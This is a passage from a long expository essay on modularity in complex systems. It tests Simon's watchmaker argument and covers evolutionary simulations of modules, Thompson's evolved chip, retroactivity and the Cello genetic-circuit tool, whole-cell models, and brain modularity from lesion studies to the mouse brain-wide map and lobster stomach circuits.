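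Multiplying 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 gives roughly 4,000, which was Simon's estimate of how many times longer Tempus takes.

The exact figure is about half that. If p is the chance of an interruption at each step, the expected number of steps needed to complete an unbroken run of n parts is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

With p at 0.01, Tempus's run of 1,000 parts takes about 2.3 million steps. Each of Hora's runs of ten parts takes about 10.6 steps, so his 111 runs take about 1,170, and Tempus needs about 2,000 times as long. Simon's estimate is too high because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Hora loses an average of five parts when the phone rings, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take all ten steps.

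Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of an interruption per step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Tempus's time divided by Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

In the last row Hora is slower, because he spends 110 extra steps joining subassemblies and gains almost nothing from them.

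Simon did not take his number seriously either. In the biological version of the story, parts drift into a small space at a constant rate, and each has the same chance of drifting away before the next arrives, unless the group has reached a stable form. He called these assumptions "not particularly realistic", though he thought they understated the advantage of hierarchy. His more extreme example was a safe with ten dials that each have 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Simon was not sure which story modeled evolution better. Both require something to preserve partial successes, but they don't show that useful ones exist on the way to a living cell.

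Simon used this argument to explain why nature is full of hierarchies. He reasoned that, among complex forms, hierarchies are "the ones that have the time to evolve". The argument doesn't show that organisms are modular, because evolution mostly makes small changes to whole living organisms rather than joining loose parts. A harmful mutation may kill its carrier, but the rest of the population survives, so evolution doesn't have to start again from single molecules. Every ancestor that lived long enough to reproduce was a stable intermediate form, whether or not it had modules.

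Some organisms did arise when separate organisms joined. Mitochondria, which supply most animal and plant cells with energy, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. But parts that were once separate may not stay separate. Most of the original bacterial genes have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, and mitochondria can no longer live alone. Simon's notion of hierarchy is also too broad to help here, since he counted even a nylon molecule, a long chain of identical units, as a hierarchy with a span of one.

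### Goals that change

Researchers cannot watch modules evolve over millions of years, so they simulate evolution on computers. They make random changes to a population of networks, keep the networks that do best at some task, and repeat. If the task stays the same, the resulting networks are usually not modular. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, note that even a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that improve its performance and make it less modular.

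Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that modules can evolve if the task keeps switching between goals that share subproblems. They evolved circuits of NAND gates with four inputs, x, y, z and w. One goal was to compute (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w), where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and the other goal had OR in place of AND. They switched between the goals every 20 generations, and the circuits evolved a separate module for each XOR. This arrangement does well because an XOR needs four NAND gates, while an AND needs two and an OR needs three, so a circuit with two separate XOR modules can keep eight gates when the goal changes and replace only the last few.

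Changing goals can remove unnecessary links from a network. Suppose its output is ax + by, where evolution can alter a and b. If the output must be 1 when x and y are both 1, any a and b that add up to 1 will do, such as a half each. Now suppose this goal alternates with another, in which the output must be 1 when x is 1 and y is −1. This requires a − b to be 1 as well. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both goals, which means removing the link from y. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) used a simple model that they could solve exactly to explain why modules appear so fast under changing goals of this kind.

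There is some evidence of the effect in nature. Parter and colleagues found that bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. This is only a correlation, and nobody knows how many natural environments change in a way that keeps the same subproblems, or whether they change often enough. Switching between targets is not enough on its own to increase modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts and parasites in which the target switched back and forth, and modularity did not increase under any of the settings tested, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest.

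### Connections that cost something

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an explanation for modules that does not need a changing environment. Connections use material, energy and time, so selection may favour networks with fewer or shorter ones, and modules may be a side effect. They simulated an eye with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, which fed a small network of artificial neurons. Some patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both sides contained an object.

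Each run lasted 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000 networks. In 50 runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible pictures a network judged correctly. In another 50, it also favoured networks with short connections, but only a quarter of the time. Clune and colleagues later changed the task, so that networks had to report an object on either side, and counted how many generations they took to adapt.

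| Typical (median) result | Selection for performance only | Selection for performance and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged correctly | 98 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

In 56 per cent of the runs with a penalty on connections, the clusters matched the task, with the left and right pixels feeding into different clusters. This never happened without the penalty. A wider search found non-modular networks that also performed perfectly, so selection for performance alone does not favour modular networks.

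A separate experiment suggests that clusters in a network don't always do separate jobs. Clune and colleagues gave the networks a task they regarded as non-modular, reporting whether any four pixels were black. Every answer depends on information from the whole eye, yet networks with a connection cost still had a higher Q than those without, though lower than on the two-sided task. If cells have clusters because of connection costs, some of these clusters may be structural modules without being functional ones.

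It is also uncertain how far the explanation applies inside a cell. The best evidence that organisms save on connections comes from blood vessels and nervous systems, where a longer connection uses more material. For cells, Clune and colleagues suggest that a gene has limited room nearby for the proteins that regulate it, and that a protein has a limited surface for others to attach to. These limits are plausible, but the paper presents them as hypotheses for future work.

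Connection costs may produce hierarchy as well as modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that simulated networks without a connection cost did not become hierarchical, even when their task was hierarchical. With a cost, they became modular and hierarchical. The hierarchical networks also adapted faster to new tasks, even after accounting for differences in modularity.

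Modularity can also evolve in simulations where the goal doesn't change. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010), a single set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity in one part of the body while keeping an old pattern in another, and modules prevent the two from interfering. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* traces modularity partly to how mutations change the strength of links. With a modular goal, modules evolved only when mutations multiplied a link's strength by a random number, not when they added one. After most multiplications a link of 0.01 stays weak, so weak links accumulate, whereas addition soon makes a weak link strong again.

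Several of these processes may operate at once, and they would produce different modules. Changing goals favour a module for each recurring subproblem, which would help biologists work out what each part does. Connection costs favour clusters whatever the task. The simulations show that evolution can produce modules, but biologists still have to find out which modules real cells contain.

### A circuit with no clean boundaries

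Thompson's tone-detecting chip shows what can happen when selection is based on performance alone. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a corner of the chip with 10 × 10 cells, configured by a string of 1,800 bits. He began with 50 random strings and bred later generations from the better ones. To score a circuit, his equipment played it five half-second bursts of a 1-kilohertz tone and five of a 10-kilohertz tone, and compared its average output voltage for the two. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. It did this without a clock to time the tones. Each cell reacts within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the tones lasts a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a second.

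Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. His program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value, and kept the change only if the circuit still worked as well as before. After many rounds, 32 of the 100 cells remained. These included the cells without a wired path to the output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell took its output as an input. Thompson thought such cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic effects. Several other cells had so little influence that fixing any one of them seemed harmless, so testing cells one at a time would have missed them. The damage became obvious only after the program had fixed them all.

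The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7 per cent lower. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

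Thompson left out the restrictions that engineers put on how parts interact, so the evolved design could use side effects that an engineer would have blocked. Molecules in a cell share the same fluid and constantly bump into one another, which creates many side effects that cells could also evolve to use.

But Thompson selected circuits for one fixed task on one patch of silicon. Organisms have to survive in varying conditions, and in sexually reproducing species each gene is combined with a different mixture of other genes in every generation. A gene that worked only in one exact combination would probably not last. Thompson planned to introduce similar variation for future circuits by testing each one on about ten chips at different temperatures. His result shows that success at a task does not guarantee modules, but it is little evidence of how often evolution under natural conditions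 produces them.

### Modules made of many molecules

Hartwell, Hopfield and colleagues (1999), in *From molecular to modular cell biology*, argued that biologists should look for modules above the level of single molecules. Their modules contain many kinds of molecule and have distinct functions, such as passing on a signal, that are hard to predict by studying each component alone. This fits the functional sense of "module". The ribosome, which builds proteins, is a physically compact example. A signalling pathway can be spread through the cell and still be largely separate, because its proteins bind to one another and to little else.

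Biologists have good practical reasons to believe in such modules. *Evolution of Modularity*, an online forum post, lists several: parts of proteins keep their function when researchers fuse them to other proteins, bacteria follow a different chemical when researchers swap one receptor circuit for another, and changing particular genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be. These results show that some parts still work in a new place, but not that they work the same way there, which a model of the whole cell requires.

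### Loading between genes

Loading, which biologists call retroactivity, also occurs between genes. Suppose one gene codes for a protein that switches on other genes by binding to sites on their DNA. A researcher measures how quickly the protein's level rises when the gene becomes active, then adds the genes that the protein controls. Their binding sites take up some of the protein, so the amount of free protein rises more slowly than before.

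Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Let there be 100 binding sites, half of them occupied when the cell contains 10 free molecules. With X free molecules, the number of bound ones is

100X / (10 + X).

As the free molecules increase from 10 to 11, the bound ones increase from 50 to about 52.4. The cell has to make about 3.4 molecules for each free one it gains, so around this level the signal changes less than a third as fast as it did without the sites. If the cell breaks down only free molecules, the signal eventually reaches the same level as before. A researcher who compared only the final levels would wrongly conclude that connecting the genes had made no difference.

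Domitilla Del Vecchio, Alexander Ninfa and Eduardo Sontag analysed this problem in 2008 and proposed an insulator modelled on electronic amplifiers. The cell keeps a stock of an inactive protein, which enzymes activate by adding a phosphate group and deactivate again by removing it. These reactions are much faster than making and breaking down whole proteins. Suppose a signal that normally takes an hour to settle takes 3.4 hours under load. If its reactions were 100 times as fast, it would take 36 seconds without the load and about two minutes with it. The load would still make the signal take 3.4 times as long, but the delay would no longer matter to genes that respond over hours.

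In 2014, Deepak Mishra and colleagues reported building such a device in yeast. The load lengthened the circuit's response time by 76 per cent without the device, but with it the circuit performed almost as well as it did with no load. Natural cells also use many cycles in which enzymes add and remove phosphate groups, so some of their signalling pathways may already be insulated, though this has to be tested by experiment for each pathway.

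An insulator between two genes cannot remove every influence between them. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* (2014) lists other reasons why a genetic module behaves differently in different contexts, including unknown regulatory links, effects on the cell's growth, and competition for shared resources. For example, all the genes in a bacterium rely on the same supply of ribosomes. If a newly added gene occupies a fifth of the ribosomes that the others were using, the others will produce roughly a fifth less protein, even if no molecule passes directly between the new gene and the others. The shared supply of ribosomes resembles the ventilation shaft in Simon's building. A modeller can account for it by adding the number of free ribosomes to every module's interface, as long as that number captures most of the effect.

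*Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* therefore calls biological systems "quasi-modular". They do not meet the conditions for full modularity, but not everything in them is connected to everything else.

### Cello: making genes behave like gates

Genetic circuits are hard to design by hand because a designer has to combine many parts, balance the amounts of several regulatory proteins, and get the right result in every state of the circuit, according to a January 2026 review, *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*. *Genetic circuit design automation* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) presents Cello, a program that lets people design these circuits much as engineers design chips. The user describes the circuit's function in Verilog, a language that chip designers use. Cello works out a diagram of logic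 gates, chooses a genetic part for each gate, simulates the result and produces a DNA sequence.

Many of the gates are NOR gates, like those in the 6502. Either of two inputs makes the cell produce a repressor, a protein that shuts off the output. Each gate uses a different repressor because all the gates share the same cell, with no wires to carry each repressor only to its intended target.

These gates did not behave reliably until the researchers had insulated them from the surrounding DNA. EpiGenie's *Cello an automated composer for gene circuits* describes several of the measures:

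- Strong stop signals after each gene keep the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA from running on into the next gate.
- Each RNA copy contains a segment that cuts itself, so that the copy starts with the same sequence whichever input switched the gene on.
- A standard stretch of 15 DNA letters separates each promoter, the place where copying starts, from the DNA before it.
- The stop signals and self-cutting segments differ from gate to gate, because cells tend to delete the DNA between identical stretches.

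The researchers also measured how much each gate slowed the cell's growth, so that the program could avoid harmful combinations.

Nielsen and colleagues used Cello to design 60 circuits for the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, then built them all. The largest had 10 regulatory proteins and 55 parts. Forty-five circuits worked correctly in every state, and 92 per cent of the 412 output states across all the circuits were correct. Because the researchers made no adjustments after the design stage, this is strong evidence that models of isolated genetic parts can predict how a circuit will behave.

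About 33 states were wrong, all of them in 15 of the 60 circuits, so the other 45 had no errors. If each state had failed independently with the same probability, only about 34 circuits would have had no errors. One gate that does not work as modelled can make several states wrong, which probably explains much of the difference. This also suggests that much larger circuits would be hard to build. If every gate had a 97 per cent chance of working as modelled, about 74 per cent of ten-gate circuits would work, but only 5 per cent of 100-gate circuits would.

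Researchers have since improved both the parts and the model. The first version of Cello simply added the effects of two promoters in a row, but a protein attached to one promoter can block the copying enzyme as it arrives from the other. *Programming Escherichia coli to function as a digital display* (2020) describes a version that accounts for such combined effects and predicts how much the whole circuit will slow growth. *Precision design of stable genetic circuits* (2020) reports five circuits of up to six gates, placed at protected sites in the bacterium's own genome and built without further changes to the DNA. According to *Customizing cellular signal processing by synthetic multi-level regulatory circuits* (2023), Cello now also works for yeast and for *Bacteroides*, a gut bacterium, and can design circuits with memory.

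Cello shows that living cells can contain parts whose models combine well, but not that natural genes are such parts. The researchers selected, tested and insulated their repressors because ordinary genetic parts had behaved differently from one circuit to another.

### Simulating a whole cell

Whole-cell models test the third premise on natural parts. Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They built 28 submodels to cover activities such as copying DNA, making proteins and metabolism, and used whatever mathematics suited each. The submodels share a set of variables, including how many molecules of each kind the cell contains. For each simulated second, the submodels run independently, and then the program updates the shared variables.

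This procedure assumes that processes barely affect one another within a second, a version of Simon's short-run proposition. The program handles scarce molecules separately, dividing the supply among the processes before each step. Otherwise, if the cell had 100 units of an energy-carrying molecule and two processes each needed 80, their submodels would use 160.

*Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* summarises results from 128 simulated cells. The simulations matched measurements of doubling time, chemical composition and gene activity, and they predicted several other quantities well, including the flow of carbon through the main metabolic pathways. The matches are weaker evidence than the predictions, because the modellers had set the model's parameters partly from data of the same kind.

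A disagreement can be more informative. In 2020, Derek Macklin and colleagues combined many separate measurements of *E. coli* in one large simulation. With the amounts and speeds that other researchers had measured, the simulated ribosomes and copying enzymes could not produce new material fast enough for the cells to grow at their known rate. Each measurement had looked reasonable alone, and the conflict appeared only when the simulation combined them.

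Much of the recent work concerns JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers made by stripping a natural genome of almost everything the cell could live without. It has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (2019) extended an existing model of metabolism with a submodel of how the cell copies DNA and makes RNA and protein. At the time, 91 of the 452 proteins had no clear function.

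By 2022, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues had joined such submodels into a simulation of the whole cell. They modelled gene activity, which involves few molecules, as a series of chance events, and used ordinary rate equations for metabolism, which involves many. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that the simulation broadly agreed with experiments and that annotation or experiments supported 98 per cent of its enzymatic reactions. The simulation also revealed imbalances between the cell's processes that slow the making of RNA and protein. This is a good example of composition, because no submodel could have predicted the slowdown by itself.

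Later models also represented the cell's spatial layout. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* (2023) simulates how the cell's DNA folds and moves, at a resolution of ten DNA letters. In a 2025 preprint, *Bringing the Genetically Minimal Cell to Life on a Computer in 4D*, Zane Thornburg and colleagues combined the chromosome, metabolism and gene activity in a simulation of the whole cell cycle, from growth to division. Its results agreed with measurements of doubling time, RNA lifetimes and ribosome numbers. But the modellers used microscope images to guide the cell's changing shape, so the simulation does not fully explain how the cell divides.

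Other researchers are trying to model the cell from its molecules up. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, set out how to simulate the movements of all its molecules. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a model with 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules, packed into a sphere about half the diameter of the real cell and therefore about an eighth of its volume. This model could be the starting structure for a simulation of movement, but it doesn't show a cell growing or dividing.

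### Does anyone understand the cell better?

A complete simulation can be nearly as hard to understand as the cell, as Bonini's paradox implies. Biologists have learnt most from whole-cell models when they extracted a much smaller explanation. In Karr's simulated cells, the time before DNA copying began varied widely, but cells that began late copied their DNA faster because they had had longer to stockpile its building blocks. The total length of the cell cycle therefore varied less than the separate stages did. A person can understand this explanation and use it to predict the effect of a change. For example, if every cell had an unlimited supply of building blocks, cells that began late should no longer copy their DNA faster.

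Hartwell and colleagues thought quantitative predictions from detailed simulations would be the best test of what biologists know about cells, but they also wanted simpler, higher-level models that would let people understand how cells work. Biologists now have detailed simulations of one or two very small cells and simple explanations of some of what happens in them, but not yet a chain of simple explanations from the molecules to the whole cell, like the one from the 6502's gates to its instructions.

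Agreement with experiments also does not mean that a model contains everything that matters. In the 2022 simulation of JCVI-syn3A, 30 essential genes had no known function. Researchers have since proposed functions for all 452 protein-coding genes, mainly by comparing their sequences and predicting the shapes of their proteins, but many still need experimental tests. If a model leaves out an essential gene's function, the simulated cell can keep growing without that gene even though a real cell would die.

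## The brain: localised functions and distributed activity

If connection costs favour modules anywhere, they should do so in brains. Neurologists had a more direct reason to believe in brain modules long before anyone simulated evolution. Damage to one part of the brain often removes one ability and leaves most others almost intact.

### Specific losses after local damage

In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, along with some of the tissue around it. Afterwards, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept his vocabulary and could repeat a short list of numbers. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he also got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising.

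Thirty years later, Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman who had lost most of her ability to see movement after damage to both sides of her brain. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, but she could still recognise colours and objects. In monkeys, most neurons in an area called MT respond to movement in a particular direction, and damage to MT impairs judgements of movement. When William Newsome and colleagues electrically stimulated small groups of MT neurons while monkeys watched moving dots, the monkeys more often reported movement in the direction those neurons respond to.

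The work on MT is about the strongest evidence there is for a brain module. The chip experiment showed that recordings or lesions alone can suggest a function that a part does not have. In MT, however, damage, recordings and stimulation all point to the same function, and researchers used that function to correctly predict what stimulation would do. MT still has more than one function, since many of its neurons also respond to how far away an object is.

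### Clusters at several scales

Wiring and activity also form clusters. David Meunier and colleagues (2009) divided the brain into about 1,800 small regions and used scans of 18 resting people to find regions whose activity rose and fell together. They found a few large clusters, including one in the visual areas at the back of the brain, and most of these contained smaller clusters. This is a hierarchy in Simon's sense, but it is a hierarchy of shared activity, which two regions can have because a third drives both.

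Dani Bassett and colleagues (2010) compared the human brain and a worm's nervous system with a computer chip. All three had clusters within clusters, and all three roughly followed Rent's rule, which chip designers use to estimate how many links leave a block of a circuit. Under the rule, this number is proportional to the number of elements in the block raised to a fixed power below 1. If the power is 0.75, a block of 10,000 elements has 1,000 times as many outside links as a single element, or a tenth as many per element.

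Larger blocks are therefore better separated from their surroundings, which supports the hope of understanding the brain through models of its parts, but their interfaces still grow. A byte-wide adder passes on one carry digit however many gates it contains. A brain region with thousands of outgoing fibres has a similarly small interface only if those fibres carry a few summary quantities, and a wiring diagram alone does not show whether they do.

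Brains also have hubs, or highly connected regions. Martijn van den Heuvel and Olaf Sporns reported in 2011 that about a dozen hubs in the human brain have even more links with one another than their number of links would predict. These hubs may strongly connect parts of the brain that would otherwise be nearly independent, like the ventilation shaft in Simon's building.

### Coward's levels and Koch's arithmetic

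Finding clusters is only a first step towards explaining how people think or remember. Andrew Coward has proposed a chain of descriptions to connect clusters with thought and memory. He starts from computers, where engineers can translate a description at one level into the next because every level consists of instructions and operations that read or write data. Coward argues that brains, which have to learn with limited resources, are also under pressure to form modules within modules. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 150 areas. These contain columns of neurons, and each neuron has branches that collect signals. He thinks that connections at every level are denser inside a unit than between units.

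Coward describes the brain in terms of two kinds of operation, detecting a condition and recommending a behaviour. The cortex detects conditions. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, add up the recommendations attached to those conditions and select the most strongly recommended behaviour. A single neuron works in a similar way, firing when enough of its weighted inputs arrive together.

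His main example is the memory of a traffic accident. The scene is new, so too few columns respond to it. The hippocampus then makes some columns respond to a wider range of conditions and records which columns changed together. When someone later asks about the accident, the question activates a few of those columns, which help reactivate the others. This fits Molaison's case, since without a hippocampus he could not have recorded new groups of columns but would have kept the old ones.

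Coward's proposal has the form the fourth premise requires, with few parts at each level and the same vocabulary throughout. It also allows for parts that serve many abilities, because its modules group similar operations and most abilities need several kinds of operation. However, almost anything a neuron does could count as detecting a condition or recommending a behaviour, so the fit of these two categories is weak evidence for the proposal. A better test would be a prediction about particular neurons that follows from the proposal's higher levels but not from rival theories.

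Christof Koch, then chief scientist at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, argued that biologists need modules if they are ever to understand the brain. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports his calculation. Koch counted the ways the brain's components could form groups, because they are of many kinds and, unlike the atoms of an ideal gas, don't all interact in the same way. Three components can form groups in 5 ways, and ten can in 115,975. For 2 million neurons, his figure for the visual cortex, the number of ways has nearly ten million digits. Koch assumed that experiments would keep getting faster, as computers have, and still estimated that the work would take about 10 million years. The estimate is plausible, because the speed of the experiments would have to double about 32 million times.

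A hierarchy would make the task far smaller. If the 2 million neurons formed groups of ten, those groups formed larger groups of ten, and so on, there would be about 222,000 groups with at most 115,975 possibilities each, or about 26 billion in total.

Koch's argument shows how much biologists would gain if the brain were modular, but it isn't evidence that the brain is modular. Koch also assumes the worst case, in which any group of neurons might matter in its own way. If neurons affected one another only in pairs, 2 million of them would have about 2 trillion pairs to study, which is far smaller than a number with ten million digits. Ashutosh Jogalekar, the chemist who wrote the article, also worried that the brain's modules might change from moment to moment.

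### A map of one decision across the mouse brain

Neuroscientists have usually recorded from areas where they already expected to find a particular signal, so their results may make functions look more local than they are. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups in Europe and the United States, avoided this selection by placing its electrodes on a grid that covered one side of the mouse brain. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The 699 probes passed through 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units, many of which mix the signals of several neurons. Only 75,708 units met strict tests for a single neuron, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 areas.

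A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water if it turned the wheel the right way, and a burst of noise and a delay if it didn't. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, so a mouse could do better by learning which side to expect. On trials with no visible pattern, the mice still earned a reward 59 per cent of the time.

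| What the activity was related to | Time examined | How widespread it was |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | First 100 milliseconds after it appeared | 0.5 per cent of neurons, and no more than about 10 per cent in any area |
| Direction of the coming turn | Last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved | 4 per cent of neurons |
| Reward or error | First 200 milliseconds after the outcome | Nearly every area |
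| Speed of the wheel | From 200 milliseconds before the movement to 1 second after it began | 163 of 201 areas |

The first two rows count neurons whose own firing was related to the event. The other two count areas where a statistical model could identify the event from the combined firing of many neurons, which is an easier test to pass.

Signals about the pattern came closest to the traditional picture of specialised areas. They reached the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, but reached some areas of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 milliseconds or more. Signals about the coming turn were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker in much of the cortex. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their results rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems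 serves a given behaviour.

The companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, found that the mouse's expectation about the side was also widespread, appearing in at least 20 to 30 per cent of brain areas, from early visual areas to those that control movement.

According to the International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025), the findings challenge the traditional hierarchical view of how the brain processes information. "Hierarchical" here means a sequence in which sensory areas pass signals up to decision areas and then on to motor areas. A brain can lack such a sequence and still have parts within parts, but the map does undermine the idea that each part of the task has its own area.

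Meshulam and colleagues also used Granger causality, as in the chip experiment, to look for influences between areas they had recorded at the same time. They found strong results for pairs from all the major divisions of the brain, mostly in both directions. But some of these results may reflect a shared influence, since a mouse's movements could affect many areas at once.

### Why a signal's presence is not enough

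An area may contain information about a decision without helping to make it. In a home computer with a 6502 processor, the same eight wires carry data to every memory chip, so an investigator could detect each byte at a chip that ignores it. A brain area may likewise receive a copy of a command that another area has already issued, or hold information used for learning, which affects only later trials.

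When events occur together, it is harder to tell which one a neuron's activity relates to. The mice turned the correct way on 81 per cent of trials, so the activity of a neuron related only to the turn would also match the side of the pattern 81 per cent of the time. In some analyses, Meshulam and colleagues dealt with this by comparing trials that differed in only one respect, but they could not separate the reward from the licking that followed it. During rewards, activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second, in step with the tongue, which suggests that much of the widespread "reward" signal was related to movement.

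The best way to find out whether an area contributes is to interfere with it. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) gave mice a similar task in which they could also earn a reward by keeping the wheel still if no pattern appeared. Movement-related activity spread over the whole upper surface of the cortex. The researchers then used mice whose inhibitory neurons responded to light, so they could silence any of 52 sites in the cortex by aiming a laser at it.

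Silencing biased the choice between left and right only in the visual cortex and a frontal area called MOs. It reduced choices of the pattern on the side opposite the silenced area by 35 percentage points in the visual cortex and by 22 in MOs. The mice behaved as if the pattern on that side were missing. The main areas for movement and touch carried the strongest signals about whether the mouse would move, but silencing them had little effect on whether it moved.

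Zatka-Haas and colleagues also built a model that adds and subtracts the activity of the visual and frontal areas on each side of the brain. It matched the mice's choices and predicted the effects of silencing without further adjustment. This is composition on a small scale, because four measurements, two from each side, predict a choice even when someone changes one of them.

More recent work has found similarly local effects. *Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit* (2026) describes a test in which mice judged which side's whiskers had moved more. Of 17 pairs of sites, only the whisker area and a frontal area mattered for this judgment while the whiskers were moving. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation* (2026) found that silencing the auditory cortex reduced responses to a sound, and silencing the whisker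 areas reduced responses to a touch. Silencing frontal areas that prepare movements reduced both. These results are what one would expect if two separate input modules fed a shared one.

These experiments do not refute the brain-wide map, because a laser on the skull reaches only the upper cortex, and the strongest signals about the coming turn were far below it, in the midbrain and hindbrain. Brief silencing can also make an area seem more important than it is. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) found that mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns when a laser briefly silenced their primary visual cortex, but recovered when the silencing continued. The rest of the brain may at first need the area's normal activity to work properly, but not the information it carries.

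### The stomach rhythm of crabs and lobsters

Researchers have studied small circuits neuron by neuron to find out whether models of single neurons predict what a circuit does. One such circuit is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that controls how the stomach chews and filters food. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a repeating sequence.

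Even here, recordings alone were not enough to determine the wiring. In *Understanding Brains*, Eve Marder recalls how she and Judith Eisen realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits fitted their recordings of three types of neuron. They identified the correct circuit by inactivating neurons singly and in pairs, which was possible because there were so few neurons.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) then asked how precisely the parts must be set for the rhythm to work. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven connections. Each neuron came in five or six versions, and each connection had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. In about 20 per cent, the neurons fired in the right order. To find the realistic ones, they compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters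 on 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of all the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2 per cent) were within the normal range on all 15 features.

These successful circuits had little else in common. Every combination of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven connections could have any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh almost always had to be weak. Two circuits could produce nearly identical rhythms even when the values compared differed at least threefold.

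This result supports composition in one direction, since anyone who has the values for a particular circuit can calculate its rhythm. But nobody can work back from the rhythm to the values, and average values may not describe any working animal. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 16. One lobster has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. A model that uses the averages has 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so it fails to produce the rhythm. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a model neuron in 2002. The problem matters for studying larger brains because researchers usually have to combine measurements from many animals.

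The simulations show which circuits could work, but not which ones lobsters have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues criticised the conclusion that real circuits vary so much. Prinz and colleagues had offered that conclusion partly as a prediction, though they could also cite measurements in which the same neuron's properties differed severalfold between animals. Later models also show that widely varying circuits could work. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), 7 of the 15 parameters still varied over more than 94 per cent of their allowed range among circuits with closely matched timing.

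Neuromodulators are chemical signals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons and their connections behave, often over long distances. According to *Dopamine*, they can make individual neurons in the stomach circuit join a different rhythm, which moves the boundary between the filtering and chewing circuits even though the wiring stays the same. A modeller can add the concentration of each neuromodulator to the interface, as with the free ribosomes in a cell. But neuromodulators need not make prediction harder in every respect. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) found that several of them acting together at moderate concentrations made the rhythms of different animals more alike.

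### Wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly

Biologists once hoped that a wiring diagram and electrical measurements would together explain the behaviour of simple animals. *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide* describes how these were not enough in either worms or crustaceans, because the diagrams left out the neuromodulators.

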